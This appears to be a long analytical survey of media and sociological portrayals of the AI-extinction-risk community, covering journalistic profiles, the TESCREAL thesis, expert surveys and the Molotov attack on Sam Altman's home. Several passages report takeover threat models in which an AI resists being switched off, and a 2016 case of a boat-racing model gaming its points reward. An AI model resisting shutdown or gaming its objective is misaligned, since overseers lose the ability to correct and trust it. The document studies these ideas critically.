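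Whittaker also thinks the extinction scenario is "largely kind of made up". She told Fast Company that there is no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in these models and that people can still unplug the servers. But the Future of Life Institute, as quoted by Struckman and Kupiec, says the danger comes from an AI's competence and has nothing to do with consciousness. As for unplugging the servers, Hinton thinks machines that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". Whittaker's scepticism matters more to her conclusion than her argument about privilege does. Money spent on preventing extinction is wasted if the risk is negligible, no matter who is afraid, but if the risk is anywhere near 10%, ignoring it would be a disaster for the people she defends.

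Whittaker also says that warnings are only useful if it is safe to give them, so colleagues who stay silent when a company punishes a critic help to silence the next one. Gebru made a similar point to MIT Technology Review in December 2020, when she called for legal protection for whistleblowers and more independent research. Whittaker's argument does not depend on who is right about extinction, because an employee who believed that her company's next model might kill everyone would need the same protection as one who had found that its last model was racist.

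## Newspaper and magazine profiles of the Berkeley community

Most news stories in the spring of 2023 were about famous scientists and executives. The longer profiles that followed were mostly about the students, researchers and bloggers who had helped spread the fear of extinction, many of them in or near Berkeley, California. Reporters visited their clubs and homes and described how believers live as well as what they believe.

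### Whom the reporters met

Five weeks after the extinction statement, the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article about AI safety clubs at American universities, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku interviewed Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change and helped design a first-year class on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some worried more about a machine that became as smart as people and destroyed humanity. Tiku also followed Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old who had come to AI safety from animal welfare through the campus effective altruism club. Mukobi attracted students with free bubble tea and wrote that his group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned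 AI professors".

The New Yorker's profile, "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", appeared in March 2024. Much of it takes place in the West Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at a non-profit called AI Impacts. It describes the air purifiers in the corners, her stock of nonperishable food, and a whiteboard on which she had divided the cooking into tiny steps, such as "Chop salad" and "Mix salad". Over meatless gyros, a cryptographer named Paul Crowley put his p(doom) well above 80%, while Grace would say only that hers was between 10% and 90%. On another evening the reporter visited a group house whose residents had invented secular rituals to replace Sabbath prayers, and several of them cuddled in the living room after dinner.

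Kaste, reporting for NPR in September 2025, began at an event for AI start-ups in San Francisco. Jonathan Liu, who had built an AI to swipe through a dating app for its users, gave a p(doom) of about 50% and said he was smiling because "there's nothing we can do about it". Nate Soares, who was less relaxed, had spent about ten years trying to solve alignment before he gave up and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kaste also spoke to James Miller, an economist who had put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition. Miller thinks superhuman AI will probably end civilisation within a few years, but might, if he is very lucky, offer him a safer treatment.

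In an article for MIT Technology Review in December 2025, Garrison Lovely, who publishes Obsolete, interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and quoted the most prominent at length. He wanted to know whether a disappointing new OpenAI model and talk of an AI bubble had changed their minds. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but they were no less committed. Stuart Russell told him that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

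By spring 2026 some believers were protesting in the street. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, demanded an end to the AI race. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a curse on the chips that run AI systems.

### Which arguments were explained, and who did not speak

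Tiku covered the argument for extinction in about two sentences. She gave the paper-clip example and noted that the AI in it need not be sentient, but did not explain why it would resist being switched off. She then quoted Edwards, who said "Not happening" when discussing whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity. He thought there were too many humans in the loop, and that there would be for 20 or 30 years. Tiku included no reply from a believer, so readers could not tell whether his objection was good.

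The New Yorker explained much more. Crowley summarized the worry by saying that we are building machines that might become vastly smarter than us, and that this seems dangerous. Grace objected that elephants are more intelligent than mice, yet mice are doing fine. The reporter also described a real case from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers told a model to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game, assuming it would finish the race. Instead, it circled a lagoon collecting points, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. This is better evidence than the paper-clip example that a system can pursue the wrong goal, but it is far from showing that AI could cause extinction.

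Crowley was still unhappy with the result. In *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Covarrubias (2024) called the profile "honest, balanced, and even funny", but noted Crowley's complaint that it focused more on the people interviewed than on their ideas. The same could be said of any profile, but it matters more here because many readers will never see the argument set out anywhere else.

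None of these reporters quoted a content moderator, an artist whose work a company had used without permission, or someone police had arrested because of a false face match. AI ethics researchers appeared briefly as critics. Timnit Gebru told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked", and told the New Yorker that "the same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people can.) Lovely introduced the ethics camp in a bracketed paragraph. The closest thing to testimony about present-day harm came from Adi Mehta, a member of Berkeley's student AI safety club. He told Kaste that he couldn't remember the last assignment he did without AI and feared it was "automating a lot of our thinking away".

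The article in Transformer criticizes this same absence. It lists content moderators in Nairobi and women humiliated by deepfakes among the people missing from the AI safety community, but it quotes only campaigners and commentators. One of them, Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, asked of the people making decisions, "how do you know how I feel?"

A reporter profiling people who fear AI extinction can reasonably focus on quoting them. But Tiku also reported the charge that this fear draws attention away from complaints about racist mortgage algorithms, and someone who had been refused a mortgage would have been an obvious person to interview for that part of the story.

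### Prophets, cultists, weirdos, insiders and ignored experts

The same few characters recur in these profiles and in later opinion pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky is usually cast as the prophet. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), by the software engineer Ian Duncan, has a chapter on him called "The prophet", followed by "Yudkowsky's Apostles". The New Yorker mentioned his fedora, his petulance and his p(doom) of 99%. It also quoted Nathan Labenz, a tech founder with friends on both sides, who ranked the "prophets of doom" low as company but fairly high among people whose worries no longer sound so crazy.

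Some people in the industry insult those who fear AI extinction by calling them a cult. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote of "the AI risk cult". When Tiku told Mukobi that some people found the movement cultish, Mukobi said he understood the concern.

Believers often accept that they are eccentric, and several described themselves to the New Yorker as "weird nerds". In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) treats this as a disqualification. Greenwood imagines a country that ignored aviation engineers and paid "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair" to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The comparison is weak because it assumes that superintelligent AI is as unlikely as a dog with thumbs, when several of the richest companies in the world are trying to build superintelligence and no company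 is trying to breed such a dog. Greenwood is more convincing in admiring how drones were regulated, by experienced people in a slow and boring process.

Duncan also portrays believers as insiders. He writes that the rationalist subculture's "alumni staff the labs," along with the safety institutes and the foundations. Other journalists portray believers as experts whom nobody heeded in time. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), in the Atlantic, has a subheading that calls them "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". The same person may fit both portrayals, with friends at every leading AI company but little influence in Washington, where, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Lovely, "AI policy seems to be getting worse".

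Reporters do not assign these roles evenly. Grace got a paragraph about salad, while Lovely's interview with Geoffrey Hinton began with his prizes and then covered his meeting with a member of China's Politburo. Many people write lists before a dinner party, but the whiteboard seems odd because we have just read that its owner thinks about the end of the world for a living. Readers might find Grace's argument more sensible if it appeared under Hinton's name.

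### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Tiku reported critics as saying that claims about existential risk can sound "closer to a religion than research". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, develops the comparison in detail. Thelot finds the same story in many Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world:

1. People live in a corrupt and disappointing world.
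2. A prophet warns of a cataclysm.
3. A time of suffering separates the worthy from the rest.
4. Humanity comes close to destruction.
5. A higher power intervenes.
6. The survivors enter a paradise.

In Thelot's AI version, our bodies are flawed and technology is expected to free us from them. People lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens to end humanity, and a few gifted researchers solve alignment. Everyone left enjoys abundance and lives forever in digital form.

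Thelot has combined two groups here. The promise of a digital paradise comes mainly from optimists, and the people who most fear extinction do not regard catastrophe as what Thelot calls "necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build the machine. The comparison fits the community's past better. As a teenager, Yudkowsky thought AI would be wonderful for everyone, and he co-founded his institute in 2000 to speed its development. Some of Grace's friends signed up to be frozen after death in the hope that someone would later upload their minds.

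The religious comparison is most useful for understanding how believers live together. Duncan describes a Secular Solstice in December 2025, when nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for songs and readings about humanity's past and future. The event had a 28-person choir, and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest moment, Raymond Arnold told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold, who began the tradition with 19 friends in a New York apartment and has called himself a "village priest", put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%.

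People who expect to die soon can reasonably want company. But a community that provides friends, rituals and sometimes jobs also makes its central belief hard to give up, because somebody who decided that the danger was small might lose all of these. It is therefore useful to find people who came to the same view from outside, and Yoshua Bengio may be one. He told the New Yorker that he had long thought of the risk as similar to that of an asteroid hitting the Earth, and took it seriously only when he saw how fast the models were improving after ChatGPT.

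None of this can show that the forecast is false. Rituals would be evidence against it only if groups with false forecasts held them more often than groups with true ones, and people who correctly expected to die might well hold them too. Thelot's story has a similar weakness. Thelot says the rescue in step five need not be divine, and gives the example of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. So astronomers who had really found an asteroid heading for Earth, and had a plan to deflect it, would fit most of the story as well as Yudkowsky does.

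Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The world has not ended, which is a good reason not to be persuaded by conviction alone. But this is weaker evidence about extinction than it seems, because nobody would be left to keep the list if one of the predictions had come true. Most of the predictions also came from religious traditions, and a claim about what a machine with the wrong goal would do has to be judged on other grounds. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy", but that doesn't follow, because a policymaker would still need to know whether the machine is dangerous.

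Thelot's question about who gets saved is better. If salvation means uploading your mind or leaving the planet, it will go to those who can pay, and the facial recognition systems that misidentify Black people give little reason to expect a fair selection. People who promise a technological paradise should have to answer this question, but it is a weaker objection to someone who warns that superintelligence would kill the rich as well.

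### Huw Price's reply to the Post and Nature

Huw Price thinks critics of this kind misunderstand how sure one must be before dismissing a disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he criticises the Post for calling extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and for repeating the line about religion. He focuses on Nature's 2023 editorial, partly because he would rather criticise an institution than named people, and partly because Nature has more authority in science. Its editors had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and suggested that such talk, like a magician's sleight of hand, drew attention away from real issues.

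Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart-attack patients, because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, who has to prove what depends on how bad a mistake would be. If AI might kill everyone, Price says, the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside.

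Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or about one for every 10 million flights. He would treat that as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the species. If Edwards's "not happening" meant he was 99% sure, the remaining 1% would be 100,000 times Price's limit. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, NASA's engineers estimated the same 1% risk of catastrophic failure for a space shuttle launch. NASA's managers had been aiming for one in 100,000. In 1986, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold, the shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven.

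One objection is that anyone could demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and that leading scientists such as Russell are among those claiming them. Nobody can check these estimates, so his reply depends on how far we trust the people who make them. Price accepts this, and thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

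Price is right that Nature's editors could not have known enough to call the danger unreal. But his principle doesn't tell us what to do next. Paying people to study a risk is cheap, and we should need very little reason to do it. Stopping the development of AI could be very expensive, and if AI would have cured diseases, as Andreessen insists, people would also die because of the delay. Price is also a little hard on Tiku. By the end of her article, Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat but had decided there should be room for AI safety, and Steve Luby, the epidemiologist who taught the class with Edwards, seemed to find the arguments persuasive.

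### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors allege that he told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment.

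Reporters soon found a link between the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirmed that he had joined the group's public forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) adds PauseAI's account that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". He had no role in the group, and PauseAI told The Verge that he had not attended its events. Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack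 against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Membership of an open forum only weakly connects the suspect to an organisation, but his connection to the idea of AI risk seems stronger. He reportedly posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional crusade against thinking machines. A CNN report carried by KRDO also describes an exchange with podcast hosts in which he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs". Luigi Mangione is accused of killing the head of an American health insurer.

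After the attack, the press began to portray people who fear AI extinction as dangerous, rather than only as prophets or weirdos. Fortune put the words "a 20 year old AI doomer" in the web address of its story. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced the two campaigns as "anti-AI groups facing questions". RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) went furthest, saying that AI doomers in general "have begun visiting violence" on technology companies. The man it named had not been tried, and the groups it associated with him had condemned the attack.

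The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. NonZero Newsletter quotes two people who made this accusation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the doomers' ideas "do have consequences", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

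Some campaigners had used reckless language. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race would be to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording. Yudkowsky had written in Time that international authorities should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but he was asking states to enforce a ban, not inviting a 20-year-old to act alone.

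But if warning of extinction makes someone responsible for the attack, Altman shares the blame. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Also, not everyone who hates AI executives fears extinction. Within two days, police had arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house, reportedly with no connection to Moreno-Gama, and strangers on Instagram were asking where to donate to the bail fund. The Transformer article also points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives we would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

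Krishnan is wrong to suggest that violence follows logically from the book's title. Burning down one executive's house would not stop the other AI companies, and it would turn the public against the people asking for a halt. A disturbed person might still draw that conclusion, which is a good reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully but does not affect whether the book is right.

### The "sex cult" essays of autumn 2026

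Duncan published his essay on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Greenwood's followed on 25 September, and *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) came out in late October. By then such essays were a recognisable genre. They begin with the new public interest in AI extinction, trace the fear back to Berkeley, describe the people there as odd, and argue that those people should not be trusted with policy.

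Duncan's essay is the most substantial profile, and some of what he describes is serious. Former participants in the community's psychological workshops have called them coercive, and members of a splinter sect have been linked to six deaths. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay with a summary, names the organisation accused over the workshops as the Center for Applied Rationality and the sect as the Zizians. Anyone thinking of joining the community should know about this, and its leaders should have to explain what they did to protect people. But a sect that broke away is weaker evidence about those who stayed, and Bengio and Hinton came to fear AI independently of the workshops.

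Duncan mentions the deaths in the same paragraph as a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that drew in new members and a sex worker who became one of the community's most widely read writers, though neither is an example of misconduct. He also mentions Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy. According to Huxiu, Yarvin is connected to the rationalists partly because the billionaire Peter Thiel funded both. But Thiel has also counted Yudkowsky among the legions of the Antichrist, so we can infer little from his funding about what Yudkowsky and Yarvin have in common.

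Stories like these become less accurate when they are retold. Duncan's phrase was "linked to six deaths," but Huxiu's summary described a sect that had caused at least six killings. The translation also changed Coxon's deadline for human extinction from the end of the decade to the end of the century.

Gyges relies much more heavily on guilt by association. The essay describes everyone in AI safety outside Yudkowsky's circle as "in effect, a smokescreen" for it. Gyges shows convincingly that Yudkowsky has been influential. Yudkowsky put the founders of DeepMind in touch with Thiel, and Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But this influence isn't evidence about anyone's sex life, and it isn't enough to make a person part of a cult, since Altman would then be in it too. Gyges cites an OpenAI employee known as Roon for the phrase "sex cult", but in the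 same exchange Roon called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and "a good man". Gyges also says that members often deny their ties to the movement. Some no doubt do, but this claim makes a researcher who truthfully denies any tie look as if they are hiding one.

Relationships matter when they affect money or oversight. The New Yorker reported that when the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the foundation's head was engaged to Daniela Amodei, an OpenAI employee who later co-founded Anthropic. An employee of another organisation it funded had once asked about its conflict-of-interest policy, and "they just laughed". Duncan, as summarised by Huxiu, accepts that Coxon may be sincere but worries that the people who assess AI and the people they assess belong to the same circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. He wants compulsory declarations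 of interest, independent replication of results, and outside supervision. Those rules are sensible whether the risk of extinction is large or negligible. They would require the head of a foundation to declare an engagement to a grantee's employee, but not require anyone to disclose private relationships that have no bearing on funding or oversight.

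## What sociologists found inside the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed met effective altruists at AI events when she was a graduate student at Berkeley, long before magazines began to describe their homes. They were a close-knit group on the edge of academic life. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which put large sums into their causes. Ahmed, by then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study how the community sustained itself. She remembers asking her colleagues why the work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community grew. In 2024 the five researchers published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

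### Forums, forecasts, research and prizes

A group's epistemic culture is the values and working habits it uses to decide what it knows. Two groups can study the same question and disagree because one trusts experiments and the other trusts long chains of argument. Ahmed and her colleagues contend that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

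The sociologists begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI on web forums. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Eventually the student realises that one community has guided all these choices and increasingly influences companies, journalists and policymakers too.

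The researchers look for this process in four places, starting with web forums and career advice. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that people post research on the forums without peer review and others quickly build on it. The careers site 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It used to present existential risk as neglected because, in Ahmed's paraphrase, everybody was working on ethics and nobody on safety. She thinks this argument no longer holds now that AI safety has so much funding.

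The second site is forecasting, where members estimate when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in three to five years has a strong reason to change careers now. Ahmed asked in 2024 what these people will say once that time has passed, which is 2027 at the earliest.

The third is safety research itself. Ahmed and her colleagues asked people who work on alignment what they do every day and how they know they are making progress. She finds it hard to point to specific successes or measurable signs that a system has become safer. She sees value in limited technical fixes, such as watermarks for chatbot text, but doubts that such ordinary work needs a heroic story about saving the future.

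The fourth site is prize competitions, which show most clearly how community-building and research can support each other. A prize attracts newcomers with money and produces papers on questions the community cares about. The other sites work similarly over a longer period. Students read and discuss ideas on forums, career advice leads some of them to companies and governments, and their research goes back to the forums, where the next students find it.

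Much of this is normal. Cancer researchers also have conferences, career advisers and prizes, so we can't judge whether a field's conclusions are sound by whether it has such a loop. The lack of outside checks is a more serious problem, because researchers can use a mistaken forecast as a premise of the next paper.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the literature on existential risk in *AI going rogue?* and found that speculative scenarios dominate it, while discussion of power and infrastructure is scarce. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how societies use AI. Some speculation is unavoidable, since there is no past human extinction to study. But researchers who want to know whether people could switch off a dangerous system should also study who owns the data centres and who would have the authority to shut the system down.

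The critics are somewhat insular too. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors said that many of the papers had struggled to find a publisher and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power or thought they generalised too much about people. The AI safety community built its own forums for a similar reason. Ahmed found that many members wanted somewhere to discuss their fears without stigma. Both groups' reasons are understandable, but their papers also need readers from outside.

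It is also doubtful how unified the community is, since its members seem to share institutions and methods more than conclusions. Ahmed's team started with the people and projects that the Future Fund paid for. Some were computer science professors who used a grant to get out of a semester's teaching and never looked into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed also kept meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. Most of her interviewees were "very earnest", and not all of them believed in longtermism. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* also found less agreement among the experts than expected. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed such views than an outsider might infer.

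In a later interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the hosts of Computer Says Maybe summarise Ahmed as saying that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the field, and that much of that urgency comes from American fear of China. She has heard members say that if AGI turns out badly, it would at least be better if the United States had built it. Some surely think so, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nobody to build AGI anywhere.

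### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller studied published research instead of clubs and forums. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most were general conferences on machine learning or language, and three were devoted to safety or ethics. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those that weren't about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

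Papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, those that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. The annual total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

To measure collaboration, Roytburg and Miller drew a network of everyone who had written at least two of these papers, and linked any two people who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If people chose their co-authors at random, groups of these sizes would have roughly half their links within the same field, so the two fields are separate to some degree.

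But the headline figure of 83.1% overstates the separation. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a mixed record. The three percentages are exactly consistent if 46.9% of links are within safety, 36.2% are within ethics and 16.9% cross between them, which leaves no links for mixed authors. The calculation seems to have either left these people out or assigned each of them to the nearer field. In either case, the 83.1% can't mean what Roytburg and Miller write, that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

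We should also expect a high number because each author's label comes from the papers they wrote. Two people who write a safety paper together both move closer to the "safety" label, and if each has only one other paper in the collection, their joint paper may decide both labels. To tell a feud from ordinary specialisation, we would also need to know how often, say, privacy researchers write with fairness researchers.

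Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. (In the abstract, they refer to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) They conclude that the connection between the two fields is extremely fragile because it depends on a few people.

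Their own control test undermines this conclusion. When they kept the network but shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share for the top 1% to zero in both the real and the shuffled network. A few prolific people hold together any network with this shape, whatever the others study. Better evidence of a divide is the real but modest gap in how many safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, 16.9% compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

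The study also reveals little about people who fear extinction. Its safety terms cover technical problems, such as keeping a system reliable when its data change, that a researcher can work on without any view about superintelligence. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the community Ahmed describes does its work.

The result also depends on how we define safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By this definition, Joy Buolamwini's tests of face-recognition software were safety research, and the divide is within a single field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their work.

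The two fields share some problems. Safety researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, and ethics researchers want automated decisions that the people affected can understand. Roytburg and Miller suggest using safety researchers' tools in audits for bias. Ethics researchers also have methods for consulting the public that could help decide which human values an AI should follow.

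### Why AI experts disagree

Field emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts' estimates of p(doom) differ so much. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

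The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics gave an average of 2.93 to the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while safety researchers gave it 1.29.

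This helps explain the quarrels of 2023. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors argued that "powerful digital minds" is a misleading phrase that lets companies avoid blame. That objection holds if AI is a tool, but if it is an agent, calling it a tool is a dangerous mistake. Auditing a hiring program won't settle whether a future superintelligence would be a tool or an agent.

The experts were less polarised on whether to worry at all. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

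Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. In the survey, Field asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would resist shutdown. Some 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (According to the abstract, just 21% had heard of it, but in the results this is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.23). It accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

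Knowing these terms also partly reflects time spent in the AI safety community. "Coherent extrapolated volition", another term in the survey, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. A computer scientist could have thought hard about that question without ever hearing the phrase. Similarly, a believer might understand discrimination without knowing the vocabulary of fairness research.

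Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned texts. These included a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, and nobody can learn a field from a five-minute text, so the experiment would have missed small effects. But the result doesn't support the hope that sceptics will change their minds once they see the argument.

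### Who belongs to the community

Ahmed found that most of the people attracted to AI safety had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many worked for technology companies. She describes the community as a marriage of the San Francisco Bay Area and "Oxbridge" (the universities of Oxford and Cambridge). In her view, the community is less interdisciplinary than it appears and picks what suits it from subjects such as philosophy and geopolitics.

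Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that its vision of the future was "almost entirely" the work of white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. Neither Torres nor Ahmed gives a percentage. Field collected no personal information, and Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by their vocabulary, so these studies don't show what share of AI safety researchers are women or what share are white.

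If such a count relied on a survey on the community's own websites, it would miss people who take part but don't call themselves members. A study that began with grant recipients, as Ahmed's did, would miss volunteers. Researchers would also need to compare the figures with those for AI research as a whole. The community recruits from computer science and mathematics, where most people are men, so a large majority of men in AI safety might only reflect those fields.

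The narrow range of disciplines is better documented, and it probably affects which dangers members think of. A group trained in mathematics and programming will readily imagine a machine that pursues a badly specified goal, while people trained in labour law or public health might think first of other dangers. The community therefore has a reason to recruit them, whatever its ratio of men to women turns out to be.

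### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Gebru offer a more ambitious explanation for the fear of extinction. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought. The first is transhumanism, the belief that we should use technology to enhance human beings, for example by giving them much longer lives or new senses. Extropianism was an early, libertarian-leaning form of it. Singularitarians expect AI to transform the world abruptly once it surpasses us, and cosmists hope that intelligent life will spread through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

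In their 2024 paper, which appeared in the same special issue as Ahmed's, Gebru and Torres argue roughly as follows:

1. Several companies are racing to build AGI, and the profit motive alone doesn't explain why their founders chose that goal.
2. Many of the founders took it from the TESCREAL movement, which taught that AGI would bring either utopia or extinction.
3. The movement's ideals descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
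4. Eugenic attitudes, such as racism and ableism, therefore remain widespread in the effort to build AGI.
5. The resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers avoid accountability.

They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop proper safety tests.

The second step has the most support. Torres told Hendrix that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were involved in the movement before they founded DeepMind, and that Sam Altman expects people to digitise their brains within our lifetimes. Yudkowsky's part in the early history of DeepMind and OpenAI also fits this account. Torres also thinks that without these ideologies we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI now, which is much harder to establish. Alan Turing was asking whether machines could think in 1950, and a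 company could want a machine that does every job because customers would pay for it.

For the third step, Gebru and Torres examine the origins of transhumanism. In a summary of the paper, Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley popularised it. Huxley was also a leader of the British Eugenics Society. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises the connection by calling transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, which would improve people through new technology instead of controlling who has children. Ahmed adds that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of AI safety, contains thought experiments about selecting offspring for particular traits.

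This is a reason to examine what transhumanists say about disability and intelligence, but it is a poor guide to what an AI safety researcher thinks today. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient that Field used, was a prominent eugenicist, yet researchers who test software for racial bias rely on statistics every day. To show that the old attitudes survive, critics have to find them in what people now say and do. Torres's complaint that the movement's writers almost never ask what Muslims, indigenous communities or disabled people want from the future is better evidence, because anyone can check it against the books.

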